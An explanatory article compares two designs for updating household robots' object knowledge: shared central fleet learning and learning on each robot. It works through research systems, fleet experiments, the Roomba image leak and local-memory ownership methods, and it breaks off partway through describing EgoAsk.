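# Updating household robots' knowledge of objects: one shared central system or learning on each robot

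## Household object knowledge and where it is updated

A household robot moves about a home and handles the things in it, for example by clearing the table, folding the washing or putting the shopping away. Its object knowledge covers what things are, how they behave, how to handle them, whose they are and where they belong. This knowledge has to grow after the robot leaves the factory, because no manufacturer can show a robot every object it will meet in a home, and people keep buying new ones.

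Engineers have two main designs for updating household robots' knowledge of objects. In one, the provider runs a central system of servers that collect data from many robots, train one shared model on those data and send out updates. The robots that receive updates from the same central system form a fleet, and what one of them learns about an object can in principle help all the others. In the other design, local learning, each robot learns from its own home's data, either on board or on a computer inside the home, and sends none of those data to the provider. Many proposals combine the two.

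### An unfamiliar pressure cooker

Suppose someone buys a pressure cooker of a make the robot has never encountered and asks the robot to cook beans. The robot first needs to know what kind of object the cooker is. It looks like a stockpot with a heavy lid, but a robot that handles it as a stockpot may force the lid while there is still pressure inside and scald someone nearby. The robot also needs to know the cooker's physical properties, such as its weight when empty and full and which parts get hot. It must know how to grip and open the cooker, including which way the lid turns, how much force that takes, where the steam valve is, and how to tell when the pressure has gone. Finally, it needs facts about the household, such as that the cooker goes on the bottom shelf next to the oven and belongs to a lodger who does not lend it.

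Everything here except the shelf and the lodger holds in any home with the same model of cooker. Those two are personal object knowledge, which holds in one household only. *Shared robot knowledge base for use with cloud computing system*, a 2014 Google patent by Hickman, Kuffner and colleagues, includes this division in its design. A "general" entry describes a type of object, such as one make and model of refrigerator. A "unique" entry describes one individual refrigerator, with its serial number, pictures and location. The inventors prefer not to make unique entries for things that nobody can practically tell apart, such as cans of soda or the identical coffee mugs of a large office. This is sensible in an office, but in a home it would leave out a good deal, since the mug that one child regards as hers seldom has a serial number to identify it. The patent does allow for an owner to put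 a radio tag or printed code on it.

The division also covers vehicles, which a household robot may have to load, clean or plug in. In Hickman and colleagues' scheme, the entry for a car model can give the trunk capacity and correct tyre pressure, while the entry for a particular car gives its vehicle identification number and last recorded position. The location of the charging socket would belong in the model's entry. Information about which of two cars needs charging tonight and where the cable hangs is specific to the household.

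Some knowledge doesn't fit neatly into either category. According to the patent, a two-finger claw and a five-finger hand need different instructions to grasp the same cup, so those instructions apply only in homes with the same kind of robot. A lid may also stick on an old cooker but turn freely on a new one. A pattern across many homes can be general even when each fact behind it is personal. Hickman and colleagues expect most owners to let only a few robots access the map of their home, but they propose pooling the maps' contents anonymously, so that a robot unsure where to put a carton of ice cream can learn that most people keep it in the freezer.

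### Where the knowledge sits

Robots store object knowledge in several forms, and each is updated differently. The simplest is a database entry with named fields. The cooker's entry might hold its names, some pictures, its weight and the steps for opening the lid. A person or a robot updates it by overwriting a field. A map records where things are. In the Google design, the map of an apartment links to a map of its kitchen, which links to a map of one cabinet holding 8 plates, 6 saucers and 10 cups. If the lodger moves the cooker to another shelf, only one line of the map has to change.

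A robot can also store past observations and use them to recognise something again. *Life-long Learning Perception using Cloud Database Technology* (2013) presents such a store for household robots. It holds training data and the settings of the robot's recognition methods, and updating it mostly means adding records. One robot can keep extending the store over its working life and share it with others through the cloud.

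Newer robots store much of their object knowledge in the weights of a trained model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model is now often a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words and outputs robot movements. It is closely related to the models that answer questions about pictures. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, the robot version also receives the state of the robot's body, such as the positions of its joints, and produces control commands instead of text.

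*π0.7* (2026), from the US start-up Physical Intelligence, presents one such model. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines a four-billion-parameter language model from Google with a smaller, 860-million-parameter part that generates the motions. The parameters are nearly five billion numerical weights, and none of them is labelled. Engineers update them by training the model. They feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the movement they wanted, and have a program adjust many weights at once to reduce the difference.

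### Four choices that people run together

Updating household robots' knowledge of objects involves four separate choices: where the data go, where the learning happens, where the trained model runs, and who decides whether to install an update. The terms "cloud robots" and "local robots" suggest only one choice.

Physical Intelligence offers more than one way to update and run its models. In October 2026 it opened a trial service through which customers upload data, fine-tune the company's models (train them further on their own examples) and run them in the cloud. It had already released the weights and code of an earlier model, π0, for anyone to download in February 2025. Using the company's code, a user can fine-tune π0 on data from their own robot and run the resulting model on that robot, and the user alone decides whether and when to move the robot to a newer version.

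Central learning also does not require a robot to consult the cloud for every movement. According to Modal, which rents cloud computing to the start-up Physical Intelligence, the start-up usually trains its models in the cloud and then downloads them to graphics processors attached to each robot, where they run. Such a robot could in principle finish a task without an internet connection. Physical Intelligence also runs models remotely, and Modal puts the added network delay at 10 to 15 milliseconds. That is a vendor's figure from a developer's test robots, and the delay may be longer on a home wireless network.

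An older example comes from RoboEarth, a European research project that built a shared online database for robots. In January 2011, at a workshop in Eindhoven, a robot named Amigo had to serve a drink to a patient in a mock-up hospital room. Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues report in *The RoboEarth language* that Amigo downloaded a description of the task, models for recognising the objects and a map of the room. It then used the models to find the objects. The knowledge came from a central store, but the robot did not need moment-to-moment instructions from the store to move its arm.

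A robot's learning can also finish before it enters a home. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the Californian company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes excluded from the training data. Figure used a fixed version of the model for each task and did not adjust it to the furniture or objects in any house, so an unfamiliar object does not always require an update. The company reported success on 56% of whole tasks, against 9% for a comparable model without the same preliminary training on human behaviour. Nobody outside the company had reviewed these results, and even if they are accurate, many failures remain for later learning to correct.

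Otherwise similar systems can differ in whether the robot or people decide to install new knowledge. Amigo searched for entries because it lacked them. *Building Knowledge-enabled Cloud Robotics Applications using the Ubiquitous Network Robot Platform*, by Tenorth, Kamei and colleagues, describes the same kind of database for robots that advise customers in a convenience store, but there human experts edit the central knowledge and deploy the change to many robots in different places. When a model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can replace it without changing anything on the robot.

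### RoboEarth and the Google patent

RoboEarth began in late 2009 with funding from the European Commission. *A World Wide Web for Robots* (Waibel, Beetz and colleagues, 2011) presented its design and first implementation. Household use was an early motive. *Robots learn from each other on 'Wiki for robots'* (Eindhoven University of Technology, 2014) explained that a robot that has learned to bring coffee may get confused when its owner buys a different set of cups. RoboEarth's remedy was to let robots learn about such changes from one another.

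Robots could upload object models, maps and "action recipes". A recipe breaks a task into ordered steps, and a step such as grasping a bottle can have its own recipe. An object model holds what a robot needs to recognise an object and work its moving parts. The model of a cabinet included pictures, a computer-aided design file and the positions of the door hinges. Tenorth and colleagues recorded the hinge positions relative to the cabinet's body rather than the room, so that a robot could use them for another cabinet of the same type elsewhere. A pressure cooker's model would similarly include the axis about which the lid turns.

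The robots that shared the database had different bodies, so an entry made by one might be useless to another. RoboEarth therefore compared each robot's description of its own joints, sensors and software with the requirements listed in each recipe. In the worked example, a robot has to fetch water. The recipe requires a map of the surroundings, which the robot does not have, so the system searches the database and finds two. One requires a tilting laser scanner, but the other requires only some kind of laser scanner, which this robot has, so the system picks the second map. It then checks the requirements of each piece it adds, until nothing is missing. Tenorth and colleagues caution that the check can show that something is definitely missing but cannot guarantee that the robot will succeed.

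A larger limit was that RoboEarth could not pass on much about motion paths, forces or accelerations, so each robot had to work these out for itself. Markus Waibel, a member of the project, explained in Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* (2013) that such data are often too specific to one robot's hardware. Robots can easily share a map or the way a door opens. The lid of a pressure cooker is harder, because a robot that knows the axis it turns on still has to find the right force.

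Google's inventors, who applied for their patent in 2012, also wanted robots to share how much force to use on an object, and to correct that information. In their example, a robot receives instructions for picking up a paper cup of coffee and crushes the cup by gripping as hard as the instructions specify. A person then guides the robot's hand around a new cup. The robot records the gentler force and sends it to the central system, which revises the entry, and a second robot elsewhere picks up the same type of cup without spilling the coffee. If an object has no entry, the central system creates one, has the robot collect data such as weight and dimensions, and estimates the handling instructions from similar objects in the database.

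The patent describes a design and contains no experiment. The design could fail with the pressure cooker, because the most similar object in the database may well be a stockpot, whose lid simply lifts off. Corrections from one robot could also mislead others. Hickman and colleagues imagine a robot that has instructions to turn a doorknob by 90 degrees, finds that it needs 130, and reports the discrepancy. The entry may have been wrong, but if that one doorknob was worn, the correction would be right only for that house. The patent leaves it to the central system to analyse the feedback and, in some cases, revise the entry.

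### From entries to weights

Unlike trained models, these databases let people correct one entry at a time. If the gripping force listed for the paper cup was too high, a person could open that entry and change the number. Every robot that looked up the cup afterwards would get the new value, and the entries for all other cups would stay the same.

The closest recent parallel to the pressure cooker is an air fryer, though its history is quite different. Physical Intelligence told a robot running π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having collected any demonstrations of the task. The robot made a few false starts and completed part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. To find out where the model had learned what an air fryer is, the developers searched the training data at length. They found two episodes in which a robot closes an air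 fryer, and some further material from a public dataset recorded with a different robot arm. They think the knowledge probably came from a combination of robot episodes and the web images and text on which the model had also trained, but the size of the training set made the exact sources hard to trace.

This improves on RoboEarth in one respect, because nobody had to write an air fryer entry or foresee which fields it would need, and the model supplied movements along with the category. But engineers cannot correct only what the model has learned about the air fryer, because no single weight represents the basket or the force that slides it in. If the robot pushes too hard, they have to train the model on better examples. This also changes weights the robot uses for drawers and oven doors, so they must test how it handles those too.

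Spoken coaching makes some of the robot's knowledge readable again, since anyone can read a list of steps and see which one is wrong. But Physical Intelligence then trained a further model on the coaching so that the robot could produce the steps itself, which put the knowledge of how to order them into weights too. A household robot may well end up storing the cooker's shelf in a map and how to handle its lid in weights. The owner can correct the shelf with a sentence, but someone has to train a model to correct how the robot handles the lid.

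## The case for one shared system

The main reason to train that model centrally is that one robot in one home seldom meets an object often enough to learn much about it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning while Deploying* that each robot encounters only a small part of the situations robots meet in use. A fleet covers many more tasks, surroundings and objects, and its recordings include failures, recoveries and rare cases that training sets don't cover. The provider can train one shared model on all these recordings, send the improved model back to the robots and use it to collect better data. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work for the robot maker AgiBot, call this loop a data flywheel. *SOP* (2026), also from AgiBot, adds that every extra robot speeds up the improvement of the shared model.

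A shared system also avoids repeated training. Once a provider has trained the model to open a new kind of lid, it can copy the weights to any number of robots without retraining the model for each home. It can distribute fixes for faults in the same way.

### Objects that a home rarely meets

Suppose a particular object, such as a pressure cooker with an unusual lid lock, turns up in the average home once every ten years. A robot that learns only from its own home would wait ten years on average for its first example and a thousand years for a hundred. Ten years is about 3,650 days, so a fleet of 100,000 robots sharing one system would encounter the cooker 100,000 ÷ 3,650 ≈ 27 times a day and collect a hundred examples in under four days.

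A robot learning alone also has little use for what it learns, because on average it won't encounter another cooker of this kind for ten years. In that time, the fleet will encounter the cooker about 100,000 times. If the provider needs a month after the first hundred examples to train, test and release an update, robots in about 800 more homes will encounter the cooker without it, but about 99% of the encounters will still come after the update.

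The result depends heavily on the size of the fleet. With 1,000 robots, collecting a hundred examples takes a year. With 96, the largest fleet in the experiments described below, a robot meets the cooker only once every 38 days, and collecting a hundred examples takes more than ten years. The calculation also holds only if every meeting yields a usable example. The robot has to record what happened, and someone or something has to recognise that the recordings show the same kind of lock and judge which attempts went well.

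The advantage is much smaller for common objects. A robot that handles the same kettle five times a day has a hundred examples of its own in 20 days. There is no such advantage for personal object knowledge, because the other 99,999 robots have no examples of which shelf this household keeps its cooker on.

### How Collective Experience Learning works

In October 2026, *Learning from Fleet Experience* presented a method called Collective Experience Learning and tested it with up to 96 robots. The researchers began with π0, a model that Physical Intelligence had released for download, and trained a separate version for each of five tasks on human demonstrations. People then watched the robots work and took control when one needed correcting. Training on these corrections raised the mean success rate from 36.3% to 81.0%. After that, the model learned from the robots' own attempts in a loop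 of four steps, without further human demonstrations or corrections.

1. The robots act. Each robot sends its camera images and joint positions to servers in the cloud, where the shared model computes its movements in chunks of 30 actions, or about one second of motion.
2. Operators label the result. A person marks each finished attempt as a success or a failure and puts the objects back for the next one. The complete recording then goes to the training servers.
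3. Failures select successes. The program never trains on the actions of a failed attempt. It takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the attempt ended and searches the pooled successes for stretches in which the camera images and joint positions were most alike. It keeps the ten closest matches and adds about a second before and after each. When a robot missed the right-hand corner of a T-shirt, for example, the search returned the same step from successful attempts, with shirts of other colours among them.
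4. The model trains, and the new weights return to the fleet. The program draws chunks of successful movement at random, but favours those that failures have selected. The new weights then go to the cloud servers that compute the robots' movements.

A simple rule sets how strongly the program favours a chunk. Each chunk has a priority *w*, and its chance of being drawn is its own priority divided by the sum of all priorities. After each search the program computes

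new *w* = 0.88 × old *w* + overlap,

where the overlap is the share of the chunk that lies inside a selected stretch. A newly arrived chunk has a priority of 0.5. If a failure selects the whole chunk, its priority rises to 0.88 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.44. A chunk that the search passes over falls to 0.44, so the program is now about three times as likely to train on the first. Mistakes that keep happening keep raising the priority of the movements that avoid them, while the factor of 0.88 lets old searches fade.

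### Results with up to 96 robots

The researchers tested each model in 120 trials, 60 on each of two robots that had supplied no training data. The trials directly test whether what a model learns from some robots works on others, which is one part of the argument for pooling. The table gives the results for the largest fleet used on each task.

| Task | Robots in the fleet | Success before fleet learning | Success after |
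|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers in a vase | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |
| Mean | | 81.0% | 97.3% |

Packaging a phone was the longest task. The robot had to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and the phone itself into a box and close the lid, which took two to three minutes. The success rate rose with fleet size, from 50.8% with four robots to 70.8% with eight, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. The number of failures in 120 trials fell from 16 with 16 robots to two with 96.

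But the model had started at 79.2%, so training with four or eight robots made it worse. Training with eight robots also lowered success at assembling the stool from 81.7% to 75.0%, and training with two lowered success at charging the phone from 60.0% to 40.0%. The researchers suspect that small fleets hadn't collected a wide enough variety of successes to match the failures they met. A provider with few robots in homes therefore can't assume that training on their pooled recordings will help.

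Pooling alone was not enough either. When the researchers switched off the search in step 3 and let the program draw evenly from the successes of 16 robots, success at packaging the phone was 64.2%, 15 percentage points below the starting model. The researchers also prove that training evenly on successes should improve a model, but the proof covers only a single, sufficiently small update on recordings made by the current version. The real run made many updates and also used recordings from older versions.

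The researchers used the same 16-robot set-up to test how often the fleet should switch to new weights. Success was 75.0% with new weights every 100 training steps, 86.7% with every 500 and 80.0% with every 1,500. They suggest that very frequent changes leave too little experience with each version, while long intervals leave the robots collecting data with an outdated one. The gap between 500 and 1,500 steps is only eight successes in 120 trials, which could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the drop at 100 steps. The test covered robots that operators were watching during training, so it does not show how a provider should stage a release to homes.

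The largest run also showed that a fleet can keep learning while some of its robots are out of action. The fleet made 9,834 attempts in just under seven hours of running time. Faults such as lost network connections and flat batteries affected 22 of the 96 robots. The system restarted each affected robot's software separately while the others carried on, and the fleet lost 1.3% of its working time to faults. The researchers then replayed the day's records with every update waiting for one attempt from each robot, and found that the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts.

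### Learning from failures and across tasks

Collective Experience Learning discards the actions from failed attempts and trains a separate model for each task. Wang and colleagues train one model for eight tasks, using failed attempts as well as successful ones. They use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how its attempts turn out.

Their system trains a second model, called a critic, to estimate how good a proposed movement is in the situation the cameras show. The only reward is whether the whole task succeeded. If a robot making tea tips over the pot and cannot finish, the critic learns to give lower ratings to the movements just before the accident and, after more training, to the movements that led up to them. The robot's own model then shifts towards movements the critic rates highly.

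Pooled data make values harder for the critic to predict, because similar movements may end well on one robot and badly on another. A critic that learned only a single expected value could average away a rare success that other robots could repeat. Wang and colleagues therefore have their system predict the whole spread of likely values. They set the training target near the middle of that spread, and lower it where the spread is wide, to avoid training the model toward uncertain gains. The average score on the long tasks was 0.91 with this method, against 0.78 with a single value.

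The fleet of 16 two-armed robots did eight tasks: four kinds of shelf-stocking in a shop, making tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. The model first trained on existing recordings. The robots then worked for four hours, which gave about 60 robot-hours of new data, and people intervened when a robot needed correcting.

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but this figure mixes two measures. For the shop tasks, it is the share of attempts that succeeded. For the long tasks, it is an average over steps, with half a point for a step completed imperfectly or after one retry. A robot that failed one of eight steps in making tea could still score 0.875, even though the customer might not get any tea. The average was already 0.88 before the fleet began to work, so the four hours of shared experience added 0.07. Most of that gain came from the long tasks,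 whose score rose from 0.79 to 0.91.

During those four hours the system trained only the part of the robot's model that generates movement and left the part that interprets images and words unchanged. This protects the model's existing ability to recognise objects, but it also means the fleet was mostly learning how to handle them. To teach the fleet to recognise a new kind of cooker, a provider would probably have to train the part that interprets images and words too.

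*SOP*, which AgiBot's researchers presented in January 2026, contributes the loop that connects the robots to the shared model. The robots upload each attempt when it ends, a central server trains the model, and the robots fetch new weights within seconds or tens of seconds. They switch to the new weights only between attempts, so the model never changes halfway through folding a shirt. The loop can use different training methods, and the researchers tried two. After three hours with the better one, ten robots had success rates of 94% at stocking shelves, 96% at folding laundry and 98% at assembling boxes. The system counts each task equally in training so that none crowds out the others, and it draws between 20% and 80% of each task's examples from new recordings.

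A comparison in *SOP* shows why a provider would want robots to learn from their own experience. The researchers tested two ways to improve a model trained on half of their demonstration data. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of practice, with people correcting mistakes, raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Practice exposes a particular model's mistakes, which demonstrators cannot foresee. This is a reason for robots to learn after deployment, whether they share a system or learn alone.

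### More robots or more data

The case for pooling depends on evidence that a fleet learns things a single robot would not, or at least learns them much sooner. Of these two claims, the experiments better support the one about speed.

In both experiments that varied fleet size, larger fleets also collected more data. Collective Experience Learning held the collection time per robot fixed, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. Its largest run took about 660 robot-hours. A single robot working eight hours a day would need nearly 12 weeks to collect as much, and the experiment does not show whether it would then perform as well as the fleet.

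*SOP* allows a rough separation of the two. On the shelf-stocking tasks, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach an 80% success rate, two robots took 126.5 minutes and four took 71.7. *SOP* calls this speed-up nearly linear, although four robots were 2.4 times as fast as one. Multiplying each time by the number of robots gives about 174, 253 and 287 robot-minutes, so the larger fleets reached the target sooner but used more experience in total. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the fleets, because the central server also needs time to train, however fast the data arrive. Within 180 minutes, the success rate reached 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four, but the four had up to four times as much data.

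There is also evidence that training data should come from more than one robot. In preparing the starting models for Collective Experience Learning, the researchers found that training on human corrections from a single robot cut success at assembling the stool from 63.3% to 1.7%, while corrections from four robots raised it to 80.0%. They think the single-robot version may have been fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

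This result is less damaging to robots that learn on their own than it looks, because the test did not match what such robots have to do. The researchers tested every version on the two robots that had supplied no data, but a robot that learns for its own household only needs to work there. Close fitting to its own arm, table and lighting could even be useful. The result does show that a provider should be wary of copying what one robot has learned to all the others.

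Another comparison is more favorable to the single robot. From the same starting model, the researchers trained a different method on one robot, with frequent human corrections. After about 40 complete attempts, phone packaging succeeded in 85.0% of trials, which were again run on the two other robots. The fleet method needed 16 robots to reach 86.7%, though without corrections. Over all five tasks, the single-robot method averaged 85.0%, against 97.3% for the largest fleets. That gap is large, but the methods differ in more than the number of robots.

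### From the test site to the home

None of the fleet experiments took place in homes. In Collective Experience Learning, robots of a single model worked at one site, repeating fixed tasks whose steps the researchers had defined in advance. Even so, some robots succeeded in most attempts while others failed in most. Homes would add children, pets, and varied tables and lighting. If a provider had several generations of robot in use, its shared system would also have to learn across different bodies.

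The experiments also provide little evidence about unfamiliar objects, on which the argument from rare encounters depends. The T-shirts in the folding test had the same three colours as those in training. In *SOP*, the model had seen more than 500 shop products before the experiment began, and the researchers drew their 40 test products from the same pool. In a typical session, the robots also practised with about 70% of the test products. These results are good evidence that a fleet can become more reliable at familiar tasks with familiar objects, but they do not show how many recordings of an unfamiliar lid lock a shared model needs, or whether training on a hundred would teach it anything useful.

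Labels are also hard to obtain. During the 96-robot run, the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, and operators judged each one and reset the scene. There will be no operators in 100,000 kitchens. The robot could ask the household, or a model could judge the recordings. *SOP* names automatic detection of success as future work. For some tasks, only the household can judge success. A recording may show a robot putting a pressure cooker neatly on a shelf, but not that it is the wrong shelf.

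A home connection may also be too slow. One recorded attempt at packaging a phone takes up 1.58 gigabytes, and the test site had a dedicated 30-gigabit line to the cloud. A home line that uploads 20 megabits per second would take more than ten minutes to send the recording of a task that lasted two or three minutes. A provider could send shorter clips or only the failures, but Collective Experience Learning needs successes too. Some households will refuse to send any recordings of their homes.

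Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not explicitly model whether a movement is safe. In a supervised hall, a failed attempt spills some tea. But if the first hundred examples of a pressure cooker include ten forced lids, the fleet learns from accidents that have already happened in people's homes.

*SOP* leaves open whether its speed-up would extend to much larger fleets, and how a shared model could keep learning new skills without losing old ones. Both questions matter for a fleet of 100,000 robots, about a thousand times the size of the largest fleet tested.

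### What robot makers claim

Companies that build humanoid robots for the home make parts of the case for pooling data in their own publicity. In its announcement of the Figure 03 robot, Figure claims that a fast wireless link lets "the entire fleet" upload terabytes of data for continuous learning. In a report on its growing production, Figure states that a larger fleet generates more data for its Helix model. It assigns some of the new robots to collecting data and to doing housework from start to finish. These are the company's own statements, and the second is about the quantity of data. The small-fleet results above show that more data can make a model worse.

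1X, which makes a home robot called NEO, puts more emphasis on what a robot can do before it has learned anything in a home. In a press release, 1X (2026) claims that NEO can now generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios". According to The Robot Report, the company bases this on a model trained on internet video and then fine-tuned on robot data, and says that NEO can handle objects and surroundings it has never encountered. If that holds in customers' homes, the robots will need to learn about fewer objects from the fleet later.

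Providers have a reason to use video first. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks holds only 3,500 hours. A fleet of 100,000 robots, each working one hour a day, would record as much in about 50 minutes. But nobody will buy 100,000 robots that cannot yet do useful work. Deepak Pathak, who heads the robotics start-up Skild, called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in an interview with the newsletter. Robots must be fairly capable before deploying them yields good data, but making them that capable takes a lot of data.

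Some companies therefore pay people to wear cameras while they clean, or to steer robots by hand. Figure's *Project Go-Big* reports that Helix learned to find its way through cluttered rooms using only video of humans. This supports training one model centrally, since a single home could hardly gather or process so much video. But it also weakens the case for collecting data from every household's robot, at least for everyday objects that many people film themselves using. Fleet learning would be more useful for the cooker with the unusual lock, because few videos of people using it are likely to exist.

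## The case for robots that learn on their own

The first reason to let a household robot learn on its own is that some knowledge is true in only one home. A shared model trained on every existing video of pressure cookers would have no information that the one in a particular kitchen belongs to the lodger. There are three other reasons. The recordings a robot learns from are intimate, the robot should suit its owner rather than the average home, and it should be able to act and take a correction without contacting a server.

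### What only one household knows

In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone asking a robot to "put my cup back". The robot may recognise every cup on the table and still not know which one the speaker means or where to put it, because it can't tell either from the cup's appearance.

Such facts also go out of date without the provider noticing. When the lodger moves out and leaves the cooker behind, the household knows the same day that anyone may now use it.

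Preferences raise a related problem. Suppose seven households in ten keep their cups in a wall cabinet. A shared model that follows the majority will put cups away correctly in those seven homes and wrongly in the other three, and more data will only make it more likely to choose the wall cabinet. One of the three may belong to a wheelchair user who can't reach that high. When she has the robot put the cups lower down, her correction applies only to her own home. A central system that treats it as a correction about cups in general would either let the majority override it or make the robots in the other seven homes slightly worse.

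When a preference is a quantity, such as an angle, the average across owners may suit none of them. If half of all owners want the bedroom door open at 90 degrees and half want it shut, a model trained to minimise its average squared error will leave every door at 45 degrees. A provider can avoid this by giving the shared model each household's preference as an extra input, but that preference still has to be collected from the household and stored.

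### Pictures from inside the home

To learn from homes, a provider has to collect recordings of them, and people often have to look at the recordings to label them. MIT Technology Review's *A Roomba recorded a woman on the toilet* reports that in 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner recorded the insides of homes in North America, Europe and Asia. iRobot passed images to Scale AI, a San Francisco company whose contract workers draw boxes around objects and name them. Workers in Venezuela then posted some of the images in online groups for discussing their work. The magazine obtained 15 screenshots, including a series showing a young woman on the toilet and an image of a boy of eight or nine lying on a hallway floor, his face clearly visible.

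iRobot said that these robots had hardware and software never sold to consumers, and that it had given them to paid collectors and employees who had signed agreements to send back video. Each robot had a green sticker warning that it was recording. iRobot also said that sharing the images broke a non-disclosure agreement with the labelling company, and that it had ended that company's contract. The case therefore doesn't show that vacuum cleaners sold in shops leak pictures.

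A signed agreement may do little to protect people. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reported that nearly a dozen participants felt misled. The agreements they shared with the magazine allowed iRobot to use video for machine learning, but did not explicitly mention that other people would view it. iRobot replied that tests involving labelled images had additional terms. One tester, who works in IT for a bank, thought the company had disclosed the collection responsibly, but objected that a contractor could export the data. Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project pointed out that one person's signature had to serve as consent for everyone in the home.

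Learning inside the home closes this route, because no labelling company receives the pictures. The household or the robot then has to supply the labels that the company's workers would have provided.

Some makers now let owners keep the data at home. In October 2026 DJI released Local Data Mode for its ROMO 2 robot vacuums. According to the Australian technology site techAU, the mode disconnects the robot's app from the internet, and the robot stores and processes its maps, images and navigation data on board. The first set-up still needs a connection. DJI promises in *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* that the robot uploads no video or map data in this mode.

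A robot can keep every picture at home and still not learn from them, because its model's weights may never change between firmware updates. DJI promises local storage and processing, but it does not promise that the vacuum will get better at recognising a family's socks by encountering them. If the model mistakes a dark rug for the top of a staircase, it may go on doing so until the maker sends a better one. An owner who switches on a mode that keeps data local gains privacy and withholds the home's pictures from any central training, but the robot may not learn from them either.

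### Acting without a server

A robot that needs a server for each movement has to stop when the connection fails. This is inconvenient if the robot is vacuuming, but dangerous if it is carrying a pan of hot oil. According to techAU, the ROMO 2 can navigate, avoid obstacles and run cleaning cycles offline in Local Data Mode.

Models that control a robot's arms and hands can also run on its own computer. Google DeepMind announced one such vision-language-action model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, in June 2025. The company reported that developers could adapt it to new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. At three minutes each, a hundred demonstrations would take five hours, which is reasonable for a laboratory but a lot to ask of a family that wants to change how its robot folds towels. The figure also doesn't indicate whether the training itself takes place on the robot.

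A robot that doesn't depend on the server can also be corrected faster. If the owner says "not that shelf", a robot that stores the correction at home can apply it to the next cup. A central system would have to collect the correction, train on it, test the result and release it before the robot could use it.

### Four methods of local learning

Local learning can mean anything from saving a note to retraining a whole model. The table lists the methods from lightest to heaviest. Its figures for adapters and retraining are estimates for a model of five billion weights, about the size of π0.7. They leave out the working memory for intermediate results, which can add many gigabytes.

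| Method | Examples needed | Computing and memory | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing observations and looking them up | One or a few per object | A recognition model with fixed weights; about 11 kilobytes per observation | Delete the records |
| Keeping a map of objects and owners | One statement from a person, or repeated sightings | A small database, and usually a language model to fill and search it | Correct or delete the entry |
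| Training an adapter | Tens to hundreds of demonstrations | About 11 gigabytes | Remove the adapter |
| Retraining the weights | Hundreds or more | About 80 gigabytes | Restore a saved copy of the old weights |

A robot can store observations without any training in the home. A recognition model turns each picture of an object into a list of numbers, and pictures of the same thing usually produce similar lists. The robot saves the list with the time and place. When it next sees a mug, it compares the new list with the saved ones and treats a close match as the same mug. A map of objects and owners adds relations to these records, such as "belongs to" and "goes on".

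### Learning who owns what by watching

Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026), in *COOL*, combined the two lighter methods in a system that works out owners without anyone telling it. For each new sighting that it can't simply track from the previous frames, the program finds the 12 most similar stored sightings, groups them by object and gives each candidate object a score:

score = 0.65 × average similarity + 0.35 × best similarity.

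The program accepts the best candidate only if the match is close enough and its score beats the runner-up's by at least 0.03. Suppose a girl and her brother have nearly identical mugs. For a new picture, the girl's mug has an average similarity of 0.80 and a highest similarity of 0.90, which gives a score of 0.835. Her brother's has 0.78 and 0.92, which gives 0.829. The gap of 0.006 is too small, so the program doesn't assign the picture to either mug by this comparison.

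When a person and an object appear together, a vision-language model also describes what the person is doing. The program records the person, object, action, place and time of each event. When someone asks for "Simba's backpack", a language model retrieves the relevant events and classifies the object as having one owner, being shared or having no known owner. Its instructions give more weight to drinking from a mug than to holding it or standing near it, and more to repeated use than to a single event. Because the program stores the events but not the conclusions about ownership, adding or deleting events can change the next answer without retraining.

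The researchers tested the system on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, in a four-room office with ten people and 20 objects. In 50 runs covering five kinds of command, the robot reached the right place 47 times. It found the right one of two similar backpacks in nine runs out of ten, and did as well when somebody had since moved it. These are good results for a hard problem, but the researchers had loaded the memory with the observations each task required, and the robot only had to stop within a metre of the object.

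A test on three hours of sitcom footage was harder in one respect, because the program had to detect the people, objects and events itself. It answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly. Removing 40% of the detections lowered this only to 81%, but swapping half the identities lowered it to 50%. A robot that misses many sightings can still learn who owns what if it doesn't confuse the people.

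The language model ran on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, and took up to about two seconds to respond. Huber and colleagues don't state whether the card was on the robot. In a home, the card could sit in a cupboard and the learning would still be local. The system needs little storage because it keeps text and lists of numbers instead of images. Even 10,000 observations a day would take up 110 megabytes, or about 40 gigabytes a year.

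Such a memory still contains private information. The lists of numbers can be enough to recognise a person again, so the researchers obtained consent from everyone involved. One of the program's tools returns the latest location of a named person. Keeping the memory at home hides it from the provider, but a jealous partner could still get this information by questioning the robot. The robot also looks for places where it is likely to see people handling things. In a 4.5-hour run, it spent more time in rooms with human activity, which in a home would include the bedroom and the bathroom.

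### Learning by asking

EgoAsk takes a more direct approach and asks the owner, who wears smart glasses that share their view with the system. When the owner handles an object, the program lists household tasks in which the robot might need that object, works out which personal facts would affect those tasks, and removes the facts it already has. A language model then gives each missing fact two scores from 0 to 2, one for its relevance to what the owner is doing and one for its usefulness to the robot. The program multiplies the scores and asks about the fact with the highest product.

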